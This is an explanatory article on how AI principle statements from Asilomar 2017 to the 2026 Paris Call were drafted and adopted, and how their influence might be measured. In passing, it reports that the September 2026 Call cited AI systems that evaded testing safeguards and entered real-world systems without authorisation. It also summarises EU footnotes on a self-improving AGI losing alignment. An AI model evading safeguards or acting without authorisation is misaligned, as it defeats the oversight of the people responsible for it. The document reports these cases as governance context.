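# How multi-stakeholder principle statements on AI were negotiated and what they changed

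## What AI principle statements are and how their influence can be judged

An AI principle statement is a non-binding text in which several parties set out how people should develop, use or govern artificial intelligence. The first to become widely known came from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, where researchers and company leaders backed 23 principles. Universities, expert groups, international organisations and summits of governments have since produced dozens more. One of the latest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026. The early texts focus on values such as fairness, privacy and human control. Several texts since 2023 deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

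Lawyers classify AI principle statements as soft law, meaning written rules or promises that people expect the parties to follow but that no court will enforce. Supporters and critics make different claims about what these statements cause. Supporters hope that governments and companies will act on them anyway, or turn them into law later. Critics suspect ethics washing, which is the promotion of voluntary ethics to delay or avoid binding law.

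Many of the statements are multi-stakeholder, meaning they involved more than one group from among governments, companies, researchers, civil society organisations and trade unions. Groups that help draft a statement do not necessarily have a say over its final text. For example, experts from all five groups helped prepare the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, but only governments could adopt them.

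### Laws, standards, codes and open letters

The OECD also illustrates the difference between principle statements and law, because its Council can adopt both binding and non-binding instruments. According to the OECD, Council decisions bind every member that does not abstain, while Council recommendations are not binding. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is, as its title indicates, non-binding.

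The OECD calls this recommendation "the first intergovernmental standard on AI" in its background notes, using the word "standard" loosely. A technical standard in the narrow sense contains requirements precise enough for an auditor to check an organisation or product against them. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI, is an example. The OECD principle that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" is too general to audit in this way.

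A company can rewrite its own code of conduct without asking anyone. Google published AI principles in 2018 that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the pledge in February 2025. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the Seoul summit of 2024, combine a joint principle statement with individual company codes. In the joint statement, each company promised to publish its own code, called a frontier safety framework, describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

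People who sign an open letter accept its wording without negotiating it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, has the backing of more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. It asks governments to set red lines, meaning uses or properties of AI that a text prohibits regardless of any benefits.

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026 is harder to classify. Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, started it (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*), and other leaders added their names. It resembles an open letter in form, and Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said it had no real power (quoted in Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). It still belongs among the principle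 statements because its signatories lead governments and can carry out part of what they ask for.

### The main texts, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Text | Convener | Participants | Rule of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit | Researchers and company leaders | Survey; at least 90% support for each principle |
| December 2018 | Montreal Declaration | Université de Montréal | Members of the public and experts, in workshops | Organisers' team wrote the final text, then opened it for signature |
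| April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | European Commission | 52 appointed experts | Consensus in the group |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | OECD | Over 50 experts, then member states | Mutual agreement of the members |
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Chinese universities, research institutes and companies | Joint release |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Japan, as G20 chair | G20 governments | Leaders "welcomed" them at their summit |
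| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Appointed experts, then member states | Line-by-line negotiation, then consensus |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | 28 governments and the EU | Host's draft, endorsed government by government |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 27 governments and the EU; 16 companies | Hosts' drafts, one for governments and one for companies |
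| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 governments and international bodies | Host's draft for signature |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | Host's draft for signature |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of Norway and Finland | 22 political leaders at launch | Initiators' text, open for endorsement |
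| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies on the day | Host's draft for signature |

The totals in the lower rows depend on the date. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the 88 original endorsers of the New Delhi text. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Paris Call's list changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the six governments and ten companies shown in the table. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next morning, listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine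 companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

After 2021 the conveners changed too. Universities, non-profits and standing international organisations produced most of the early texts, over months or years. Since Bletchley, governments have produced most of them, for summits or meetings with fixed dates. The subject became graver at the same time. The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

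### Four ways of reaching agreement

The rule for adopting principles strongly affects how much influence dissenters have. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that the organisers distilled published views into a list, surveyed the invitees, had small groups rework the principles on site, and then asked all attendees whether they supported each version of each principle. The final list contained the 23 principles that met a threshold of 90% support. Under such a rule, a group larger than a tenth of the attendees can block a principle, but a smaller group is outvoted and the text doesn't record its objections.

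High support for each principle also does not guarantee that anyone supports the whole list. If ten principles each had exactly 90% support, and a different tenth of the participants rejected each one, every participant would have rejected one principle. There is no sign that opinion at Asilomar divided so neatly, but the published threshold does not rule it out. A vote in favour also does not necessarily mean agreement with what a principle implies. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but added "this principle bothers me" because it seemed to imply an immediate danger from superhuman machines.

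When an appointed group works by consensus, a text passes if no participant formally blocks it, even if some members disagree with parts of it. A single member can block the text, but doing so over one sentence means threatening the entire document in front of colleagues who have worked on it for months, so members who object will often settle for vaguer words instead. The group then looks united, and readers cannot tell which sentences some members merely tolerated. Whoever appoints the members also decides which minority views will be represented. The main example is the European Commission's group of 52 experts. The OECD's experts, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, did similar work at an earlier stage of a longer process.

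That process then moved to negotiation by states, in which officials go through a draft line by line. An OECD committee of government delegates wrote the draft Recommendation, drawing on the experts' final document, and approved it in March 2019. Ministers adopted it in May. Under the OECD's founding convention, each member has one vote and all must agree to a recommendation, though an abstention does not stop the others. A dissenting state can therefore bargain over wording, abstain or refuse to agree. In UN bodies such as UNESCO, it may also enter a reservation, which is recorded in the meeting report but does not change the adopted text. Of the four methods, this one leaves the best evidence of who disagreed about what. It gives little power to companies and civil society groups, which may speak or submit comments but cannot block anything, or to experts, whose sentences the officials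 can change.

Recent summits have mostly relied on a host's draft offered for signature. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a meeting document dated 10 February 2026, contains India's draft as it stood nine days before the date of the declaration. The draft has a blank for the number of countries and "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsers' names. The final text, which NewsX (2026) printed in full, differs only by an extra comma, a new misspelling in place of an old one, and the removal of the blank. The February draft was already labelled "revised", so governments had probably commented on earlier versions, but in the last days only the list of signatories was still open.

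With this method, a minority view appears as a missing name. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris Call discussions, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An absence shows that a party declined, but not which wording it objected to, or whether it objected to any. The host also has a reason to remove wording that might deter signatories. The New Delhi text contains the word "voluntary" ten times, and both the United States and China endorsed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. The September Call includes a demand for mandatory testing before release. The day after its launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and the texts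 differ in many other ways, but they are consistent with the expectation that firmer wording attracts fewer signatures.

### A scale of influence

Conveners tend to describe their own texts as influential. The Future of Life Institute calls the Asilomar list one of the most influential sets of governance principles, and a 2024 report to the OECD Council found the Recommendation "a significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking. Such verdicts mean little until it is clear what kind of effect they refer to. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

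1. Citation: somebody mentions the statement in a later text, speech or judgment.
2. Copied wording: the authors of a later text take over its definitions or phrases.
3. A procedure: somebody sets up a recurring activity because of the statement, such as a reporting duty, a test or a review body.
4. A changed decision: a legislature, company, regulator or funder decides something that it would otherwise have decided differently.

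Citation is the easiest level of influence to find and the weakest, because citing a statement takes almost no effort. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits both the Seoul commitments and the September Call with laying groundwork, in one sentence that also covers three other initiatives. The G20 principles of June 2019, which the OECD describes as drawn from its Recommendation, reach the second level. At the third level, the OECD Council told its digital policy committee to report on implementation after five years and regularly thereafter, and the organisation opened an AI policy observatory in 2020 to support this. Signatories of the Paris Call promised a public repository of evaluation results, which will count as a procedure once someone runs it.

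The fourth level matters most to anyone who wants AI to turn out differently, and a statement can have an effect there without having one at the other three. An engineer might use a principle to win an argument inside a company, and no document would mention it. An office can also publish annual reports for a decade without changing any decisions. The changes may also be unwelcome. If the critics who speak of ethics washing are right, the largest effect of some statements was to help keep laws from passing.

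### Why the clues fall short of proof

If a statement changed a decision, the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, usually timing, copied wording and the testimony of participants.

Timing can rule a cause out more firmly than it can establish one. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frontier safety frameworks in 2023, so the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 cannot have caused them. When a decision follows a statement, the evidence of influence is weaker, because the two may share a cause. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. Seven weeks later, the signatories of the Paris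 Call promised common evaluation methods and better incident reporting. The first text may have led to the second, but the same incidents preceded both. Five of the six governments that signed in Paris on the day also already had a leader or minister on the September list, so they may have been pursuing the same policy both times.

Copied wording is better evidence of contact, especially where the wording is unusual. The Canadian version of the Paris Call lists "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the French and Dutch versions add "verification" in the same passage, so a future law that reproduced the passage might show which version its drafters used. But copying doesn't show that drafters needed the statement. Those who have already decided to regulate AI must define it, and borrowing a definition saves them work. Borrowing can also go in both directions. When the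 OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, it replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly for "alignment with other international processes". Someone comparing only the finished texts could easily be wrong about which one borrowed from the other.

Participants know things that no published text contains, such as which sentence was nearly included or which delegation threatened to walk out. They are often the only source for rejected wording. But their reputations are tied to the result. A convener gains if the text seems important, and a defeated member may overestimate the harm done by the defeat. Even a candid drafter usually saw only the drafting, and cannot say why a ministry or a company board made a choice three years later.

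Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives a somewhat better idea of what signatories would have done without signing. For the Paris Call, the comparison group can include Google and Meta, two large AI developers that did not sign. But companies choose whether to sign, and one that already planned to publish its test results gives up less by promising to do so. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads a set of principles. Researchers can do this with software developers working on a sample task, but not with governments deciding whether to pass a law.

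The case for influence is strongest when several pieces of evidence agree and rival explanations fail. Suppose a legislature adopts a duty first proposed in a particular statement, the clause uses a phrase found only in that statement, and the official who wrote it recalls taking it from there. That would be good evidence that the statement was the source. But the legislature might have taken much the same duty from another text in the table, since several contain similar proposals. The outcome might therefore have been much the same without any one statement, even if the statements together changed a good deal.

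## Asilomar and Montreal: principles drafted by conference and public workshop

The Future of Life Institute held the Asilomar conference from the evening of 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on 8 January. It followed the precedent of a famous 1975 meeting at the same Californian conference centre, where 140 scientists met to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genetic material from one organism into another. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that the US National Institutes of Health turned those rules into guidelines for research funding a year later. No agency was ready to do the same with the 2017 principles, so they could work only by persuading people.

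### Who was invited

Attendance was by invitation, and the institute's account of the drafting gives no criteria for choosing guests. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the institute's record of the event, names about 155 attendees. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, gives 150. Blue and Hogan give over 1,000, which appears to be a mistake.

Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM. The guests included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who were both at OpenAI. Altman now runs OpenAI, and Amodei runs its rival Anthropic. Economists, philosophers and lawyers also attended. Civil society had few representatives, among them speakers from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch.

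The Asilomar conference had fairly clear gaps in representation. One afternoon session covered automation and work, with panellists from universities and from companies such as Google, Baidu and LinkedIn, but the schedule lists nobody from a trade union. According to *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex blog post by the attendee Scott Alexander, most guests were American or European. When they discussed the danger of an AI arms race, they realised they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

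Many guests also had ties to the institute. Two of the conference's sponsors, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, spoke on its panels, and 25 people, about one attendee in six, had just given talks at a workshop for the institute's grant recipients. The institute influenced the result by choosing who voted, though these ties don't mean the guests voted as it wished.

### From a long list to 23 principles

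The Future of Life Institute said it wanted to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". Its staff read existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, then condensed the list by looking for overlap and ways to simplify. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, approved of this method. In an interview with Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, he called the result "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineers' association. But an idea that appeared in only one report could drop out at this stage, before any attendee had seen it.

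Attendees were then surveyed before the conference for improvements and additional principles, and the institute revised the list significantly in response. At Asilomar, small groups went through the new list, adding several principles, rewording others and in several cases writing competing versions of the same one.

The schedule shows only two afternoon breakout sessions of two hours each. Alexander also describes a lunch at which each table discussed the proposals, suggested new wording and decided which ones to support. He considered most of them "generic platitudes". A Harvard philosophy professor led a calm discussion at his table, but Alexander's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". His account is jocular and partly second-hand, but it suggests that some guests found the proposals less harmless than he did.

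The institute has not said how many versions it included in the final survey of attendees, how many people responded, what share of them supported each principle, or how it chose between two versions of the same principle if both reached 90%.

Other sources fill few of these gaps. The organisers discouraged guests from reporting who said what, under a rule they nicknamed the "FrieNDA", a pun on non-disclosure agreements. The Future of Life Institute has also rewritten its account of the procedure. Its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the institute's hope, in the original post, that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". The current version lacks that sentence. It says the principles "have since become" among the most influential of their kind, a claim that must have been added after 18 January 2017, the date on the page.

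### What a 90% threshold selects for

If everyone on the attendee list voted, 16 people could block a principle. Each principle therefore had to be acceptable both to people who took superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) seriously and to several well-known researchers who publicly doubted it, as well as to company executives and civil liberties lawyers.

Adding qualifiers is one way to satisfy such a group. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for AI systems to be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and state that the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. These qualifiers let whoever applies the principles decide how strict they are.

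Drafters can also name a problem without proposing a remedy. Lin mentioned in his interview that the United Nations had agreed in December 2016 to hold meetings on whether to regulate "killer robots". The Asilomar principle on this subject is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", with no reference to regulation, a treaty or a ban.

Yet some of the principles are firm. AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", and superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Attendees from many competing companies approved both, but nobody had such a system in 2017, so neither principle required anyone to change what they were doing. The threshold also let through a strict duty that applied to existing systems. Under the principle on "failure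 transparency", if any AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Alexander noted that the conference heard repeatedly that most machine learning systems could not give reasons for their decisions, so perhaps the attendees read this principle as a goal for research. The vote counts might show whether it passed more narrowly than the others.

A principle that 85% of the attendees wanted would have failed. No public list of rejected principles seems to exist, so the only clue to what was rejected is what the final text omits. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the 23 principles, and "fair" appears once, in a research question about legal systems. Yet Alexander lists biased algorithms among the conference topics. A principle on bias may have fallen just short of approval, the drafters may have folded it into the broader one on human dignity and rights,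 or nobody may have proposed one.

A much lower threshold would have left a better record. In 2025, the organisers of a biotechnology summit marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar meeting accepted any text that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. They accepted 27 texts, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Such a collection doesn't represent the views of the whole meeting, since most attendees may disagree with any given text, but it shows outsiders what the minorities wanted.

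### Signing while disagreeing

The principle called "Capability Caution" begins with "There being no consensus", which is unusual for a consensus text. It then advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI could eventually become. People who expect superintelligence and people who don't can both sign this, because neither group has to give up its prediction.

This principle bothered the computer scientist Dan Weld. He accepted it as ordinary scientific modesty but thought its implied warning about superhuman AI distracted from likelier problems. He was much more worried about job loss and about terrorists using AI to kill people. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, read the same sentence as a reason to prepare for superintelligence. He argued that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that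 AI "will become maximally capable". This is also a strong assumption about capabilities, but the principle doesn't rule it out.

The list includes a caution against assuming that AI will stop at some level, but none against assuming that it will go further. This imbalance may be why Weld sensed a message in the sentence even though he accepted its literal content.

Other signatories had different complaints. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the principle on aligning AI with human values was too narrow because it covered only "highly autonomous" systems. She wanted it to include systems that leave the final decision to a human. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran an AI policy group in Texas, objected to the word "advanced" in the principle on AI's importance because she expected AI to cause profound change even before it became advanced.

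Lin's objections went furthest. One principle requires efforts to reduce catastrophic risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", and he asked whether this meant the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the product of the two. He feared that using the product would let remote catastrophes dominate every calculation, and gave the example of a risk to everyone on Earth with a probability of 0.000001%. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that comes to 75 expected deaths, too few to dominate. But if the calculation includes future generations, as some people who work on extinction risk think it should, the number can become enormous. The principle does not specify who counts, so two people could both follow it and arrive at very different budgets.

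Lin also doubted that there was an AI community to agree on anything and described the field as "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities". He still thought principles "much better than nothing", but expected "a rough ride" if they became the main line of defence.

The institute deserves some credit for publishing these doubts. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 15 interviews, and 12 of the interviewees are on the attendee list. But the institute conducted the interviews itself and introduced the excerpts as the views of people who had signed, so they probably leave out attendees who rejected much of the list and did not sign. There was certainly sharper disagreement among the attendees. Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher at Arizona State University, took part in the conference and discussed AI risk ten months later on the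 institute's podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). He argued that it made no sense to spend millions of dollars on a hypothetical problem with superintelligence at the expense of nearer problems such as algorithmic bias. He did not mention the principles by name.

More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose staff and advisers had helped develop the text. The total is now 5,720. Nearly all signatories saw only the finished list, and their signatures do not show whether they interpreted Capability Caution as Weld did or as Yampolskiy did. Alexander similarly thought the conference itself had made everyone believe that everyone else valued research on AI's goals, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

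Blue and Hogan object to the whole process because, they argue, a closed meeting of this kind lets the people who develop a technology set the terms of public debate about it. Many organisers of the 1975 conference came to share part of this view. At a follow-up meeting 25 years later, they and a wider group of experts agreed that the model was out of date and needed people from outside science. The 2017 attendee list supports Blue and Hogan's complaint about who took part. Their description of the sessions as partly about "ways to circumvent regulation" is less convincing, because the session on law and policy was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

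### Montreal's public workshops

Yoshua Bengio spoke at Asilomar and also belonged to the group behind the Montreal Declaration, so the two texts are not fully independent. Their procedures had little in common. The Université de Montréal launched its project on 3 November 2017 and took a draft to the public. In the copy of the Declaration published by Montréal InVivo (2021), a life sciences organisation, the organisers give three reasons for consulting the public: to mediate controversies about AI collectively, to improve the quality of thinking about it, and to strengthen the legitimacy of their proposals. Because they sought legitimacy, they also had an interest in making participation look broad.

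Accounts of the size of the Montréal consultation differ. In Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, the organisers report 15 deliberation workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a member of the drafting group, told Canadian parliamentarians of more than 20 public events over eight months, mostly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels, again with more than 500 people, plus an online consultation (recorded on openparliament.ca). The workshops may be a subset of his events, but then the participant totals should probably differ. About 500 participants is a safe estimate from either account.

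The venues are better evidence of who came. Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists citizen cafés in public libraries, a discussion at a Haitian community centre, a workshop in a museum in Quebec City and another in an undergraduate course on security. A session on the arts included ACTRA, a union of Canadian performers. The participants were much closer to the general public than the guests at Asilomar, but they were not a representative sample, since most people do not spend an evening in a library discussing AI, and students in a course have little choice about attending.

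Over the year, the text went from seven values to ten principles. Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists the preliminary version's values as well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final version, of December 2018, gave solidarity, inclusion of diversity, prudence and sustainable development their own principles, replaced justice with equity, and dropped knowledge as a separate heading. Comparing the two versions is not enough to establish whether the public was responsible for the additions, because the project also held expert round tables and meetings with professional bodies, and the drafters may have changed their own minds.

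The Montreal process is better documented. The organisers released the results of the citizens' deliberations on 14 June 2018, six months before the final text. *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* (Voarino, 2018) then presented the method and the consultation results alongside the Declaration. The report is over 300 pages long, according to the blogger greentfrapp (2019) in *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Readers can compare what the workshops recommended with what the drafters wrote. However, the organisers wrote the workshop summaries themselves, so a remark they left out would be as hard to recover as a principle rejected at Asilomar.

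The university's group drafted the Montreal Declaration throughout. This arrangement is common, and some conveners acknowledge it openly. When more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, the conference secretariat adopted the resulting principles in its own name, as Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) state in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. The Montreal method was called "co-construction", which suggests shared authorship. Participants at a library café could raise concerns that no computer scientist had thought of, but they had no vote on whether those concerns went into the Declaration.

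## The European Union's expert group: what its members reported

The 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* had a say over the final wording, unlike the participants in Montreal's workshops. They worked on the text from June 2018 to March 2019, and it came out on 8 April 2019. Several members have since talked publicly about the drafting. They agree on much of what happened but disagree about who was responsible for it.

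The most detailed account is Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smuha, the official who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes its mandate, timetable and rules, and answers the critics. She wrote in her own name, but she was defending a process she had helped to run. The group's most outspoken internal critic is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He lost arguments that mattered to him, and he wants the debate on AI ethics to move from committees and company events to universities.

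### Who the Commission appointed

The Commission asked the group for two reports. The first, a set of guidelines, was meant to help people who build or use AI follow ethical principles, and the Commission specified from the start that the guidelines would not be binding. The second, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, was meant to advise EU institutions and governments on spending and regulation.

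Several lists of principles already existed, and the Commission wanted something more practical that built on them. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group (AI HLEG), cited an analysis of six earlier lists, including the Asilomar principles and the Montreal Declaration. The analysis's first author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was a member of the group. The Asilomar and Montreal texts therefore had some influence on the EU's guidelines, at least through this citation, but their contribution is hard to separate from that of the other four lists.

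The Commission's choice of members drew complaints from the start. In *No red lines*, an article that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations, they counted 26 from industry, half the group. They also counted ten members from consumer and civil rights organisations and only four experts in ethics.

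A simpler breakdown divides the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, so the three lobbyists must be among the academics and civil society members. Industry's share was 44%, or 50% if the lobbyists are included. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* refers to a "majority of business representatives", but neither figure is a majority. Access Now is a digital rights organisation whose policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group.

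A headcount may still understate how well some companies were represented. Klöver and Fanta pointed out that the software company SAP had links to the group through one of its employees, the lobby association DigitalEurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

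Smuha saw the group's mix of members as its main strength. They came from 28 countries, 44% were women, and they included trade unionists, who were absent from the Asilomar schedule. She also thought it practical to include companies, because they would be the ones applying the guidelines and nobody could force them to.

### Nine meetings and 500 comments

The group met in person nine times, for a total of 13 days if every date Smuha lists was a full day. It had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Members criticised this timetable. Smuha compared it with the timetable of another Commission expert group, on digital technology and labour markets, which also had nine months but only nine members.

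The experts published their draft on 18 December 2018, four days after their fifth meeting. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, gave 18 January as the closing date for comments. But the Commission accepted them until 1 February and received more than 500, according to its *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Member state officials also gave their views in January. That left the group three meetings and less than seven weeks to settle the final text.

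Commenters on the draft thought it too narrow to aim for trustworthy AI "made in Europe", so the final guidelines cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it comes from. Others feared that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which might encourage companies to treat one as a replacement for the other, so the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The draft had treated respect for rights, regulation and ethical principles as a single component of trustworthy AI, alongside technical robustness. The final version separates "lawful" from "ethical", making three components.

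The group also cut its ethical principles from five to four and its practical requirements from ten to seven. It dropped the principle of beneficence, the duty to do good. Smuha lists beneficence among the most controversial subjects but doesn't explain the objections to it.

The assessment list, a set of questions for developers to ask about their own systems, was not ready in time. The experts had wanted to test it before releasing it. They persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead, in which organisations tested the list until December 2019. The group presented the final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that the Commission later updated.

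Under the rules of procedure, the group had to adopt its reports by consensus and vote only if it could not reach one. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed and nobody wrote one. According to a notice on the first page of the guidelines, members do not necessarily agree with every statement, but the notice does not list who disagreed with what. That information comes almost entirely from members' later statements.

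### From red lines to critical concerns

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the two of them held several workshops and drew up a list of things nobody in Europe should do with AI. He mentioned four. All four subjects appear in the public draft of December 2018, under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI":

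| Red line, as Metzinger recalled it | What the group wrote in the December draft |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Such weapons raise "fundamental ethical concerns". The group supports the European Parliament's call for a binding common position, but notes that they can also reduce collateral damage. |
| Scoring of citizens, as in China | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, especially if it is disproportionate or conflicts with fundamental rights. Developers should build in an opt-out. |
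| Automated identification by facial recognition | It raises strong legal and ethical concerns where existing law or core values do not clearly justify it. |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. Developers should tell them, or enable them to find out. |

The entry on disguised systems still nearly prohibits them. The other three entries allow for exceptions, and the group added that it might later shorten or edit the list.

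Freshfields described an earlier, leaked draft that had "Red Lines for the application of AI" in place of the critical concerns. It listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The group had replaced this list by 18 December, before it asked for public comments, so the consultation cannot have been the reason. In the published draft, the members admitted that the section had "sparked lively discussions" and that they disagreed on how far the listed uses were a concern. These documents support Metzinger's claims that there was a list of red lines and that the members were divided over its contents, but they do not identify who had it removed.

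Accounts differ on why the final guidelines contain a section on trade-offs. Klöver and Fanta presented the language of weighing and documenting as the replacement for the red lines. According to Smuha, the group added the section because commenters had asked what to do when two principles conflict. But in its December draft, before the comments, the group had already warned that correcting bias might conflict with protecting privacy, and had advised readers to "communicate and document these trade-offs". The consultation can explain why the group expanded this advice into a section, but not why the group had raised trade-offs to begin with.

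Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document", which is wrong if taken literally. Smuha quotes a passage from the final guidelines in which the group declared certain fundamental rights "absolute", with human dignity as its example, and ruled out balancing them against anything else. Under the guidelines, developers who can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system "in that form".

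However, an absolute right is less specific than a ban on a particular use. A government that wanted to score its citizens could agree that dignity is absolute but deny that scoring violates it. The leaked list was meant to prevent that argument by naming the practice, so Metzinger had good reason to say that his red lines were gone.

### Who wanted the red lines removed

Metzinger blamed the industry representatives, who he said had pushed to delete the term from the whole document. Pachl agreed and said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure it was removed. DigitalEurope's members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her.

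Two members gave the same explanation, which is some evidence for it. But both wanted stricter rules and spoke to the same journalists, so their accounts are less independent than accounts from members on opposite sides would be.

Smuha's article does not necessarily contradict them. She wrote that on the most controversial points, the dividing lines between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". But her examples were advanced AI and the principle of beneficence, not the red lines, and "often" allows for exceptions. Industry may well have led the opposition to red lines even if other disputes divided the group differently.

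Bergmann's role complicates this a little, because he worked for a company yet helped define the red lines. He was doing a task for the group, though, and may not have supported everything on the list. Minutes that name the speakers, or drafts that mark each member's changes, could show who asked for the deletion, but none of these accounts quotes any.

Smuha also argued that the consensus rule prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. This answers the fear that companies could write whatever they liked, but it is less convincing against Metzinger's complaint about a deletion, because under consensus a determined minority can keep a red line out. Falling back on a vote might not have helped either. If the vote required a majority, 26 industry members voting together could have blocked a red line, although nothing indicates that they always voted or argued as a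 bloc.

### The footnote on advanced AI

The second dispute was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. In the December draft, the group discussed AGI under "potential longer-term concerns", along with conscious machines and "artificial moral agents", which would make their own moral judgments and act on them.

The argument for including these systems was that they might be very unlikely but the potential harm was very high, so spending money to reduce the uncertainty made sense. According to the footnotes, conscious machines might suffer in large numbers. An AGI that repeatedly built more powerful successors might also lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had been careful, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived the process.

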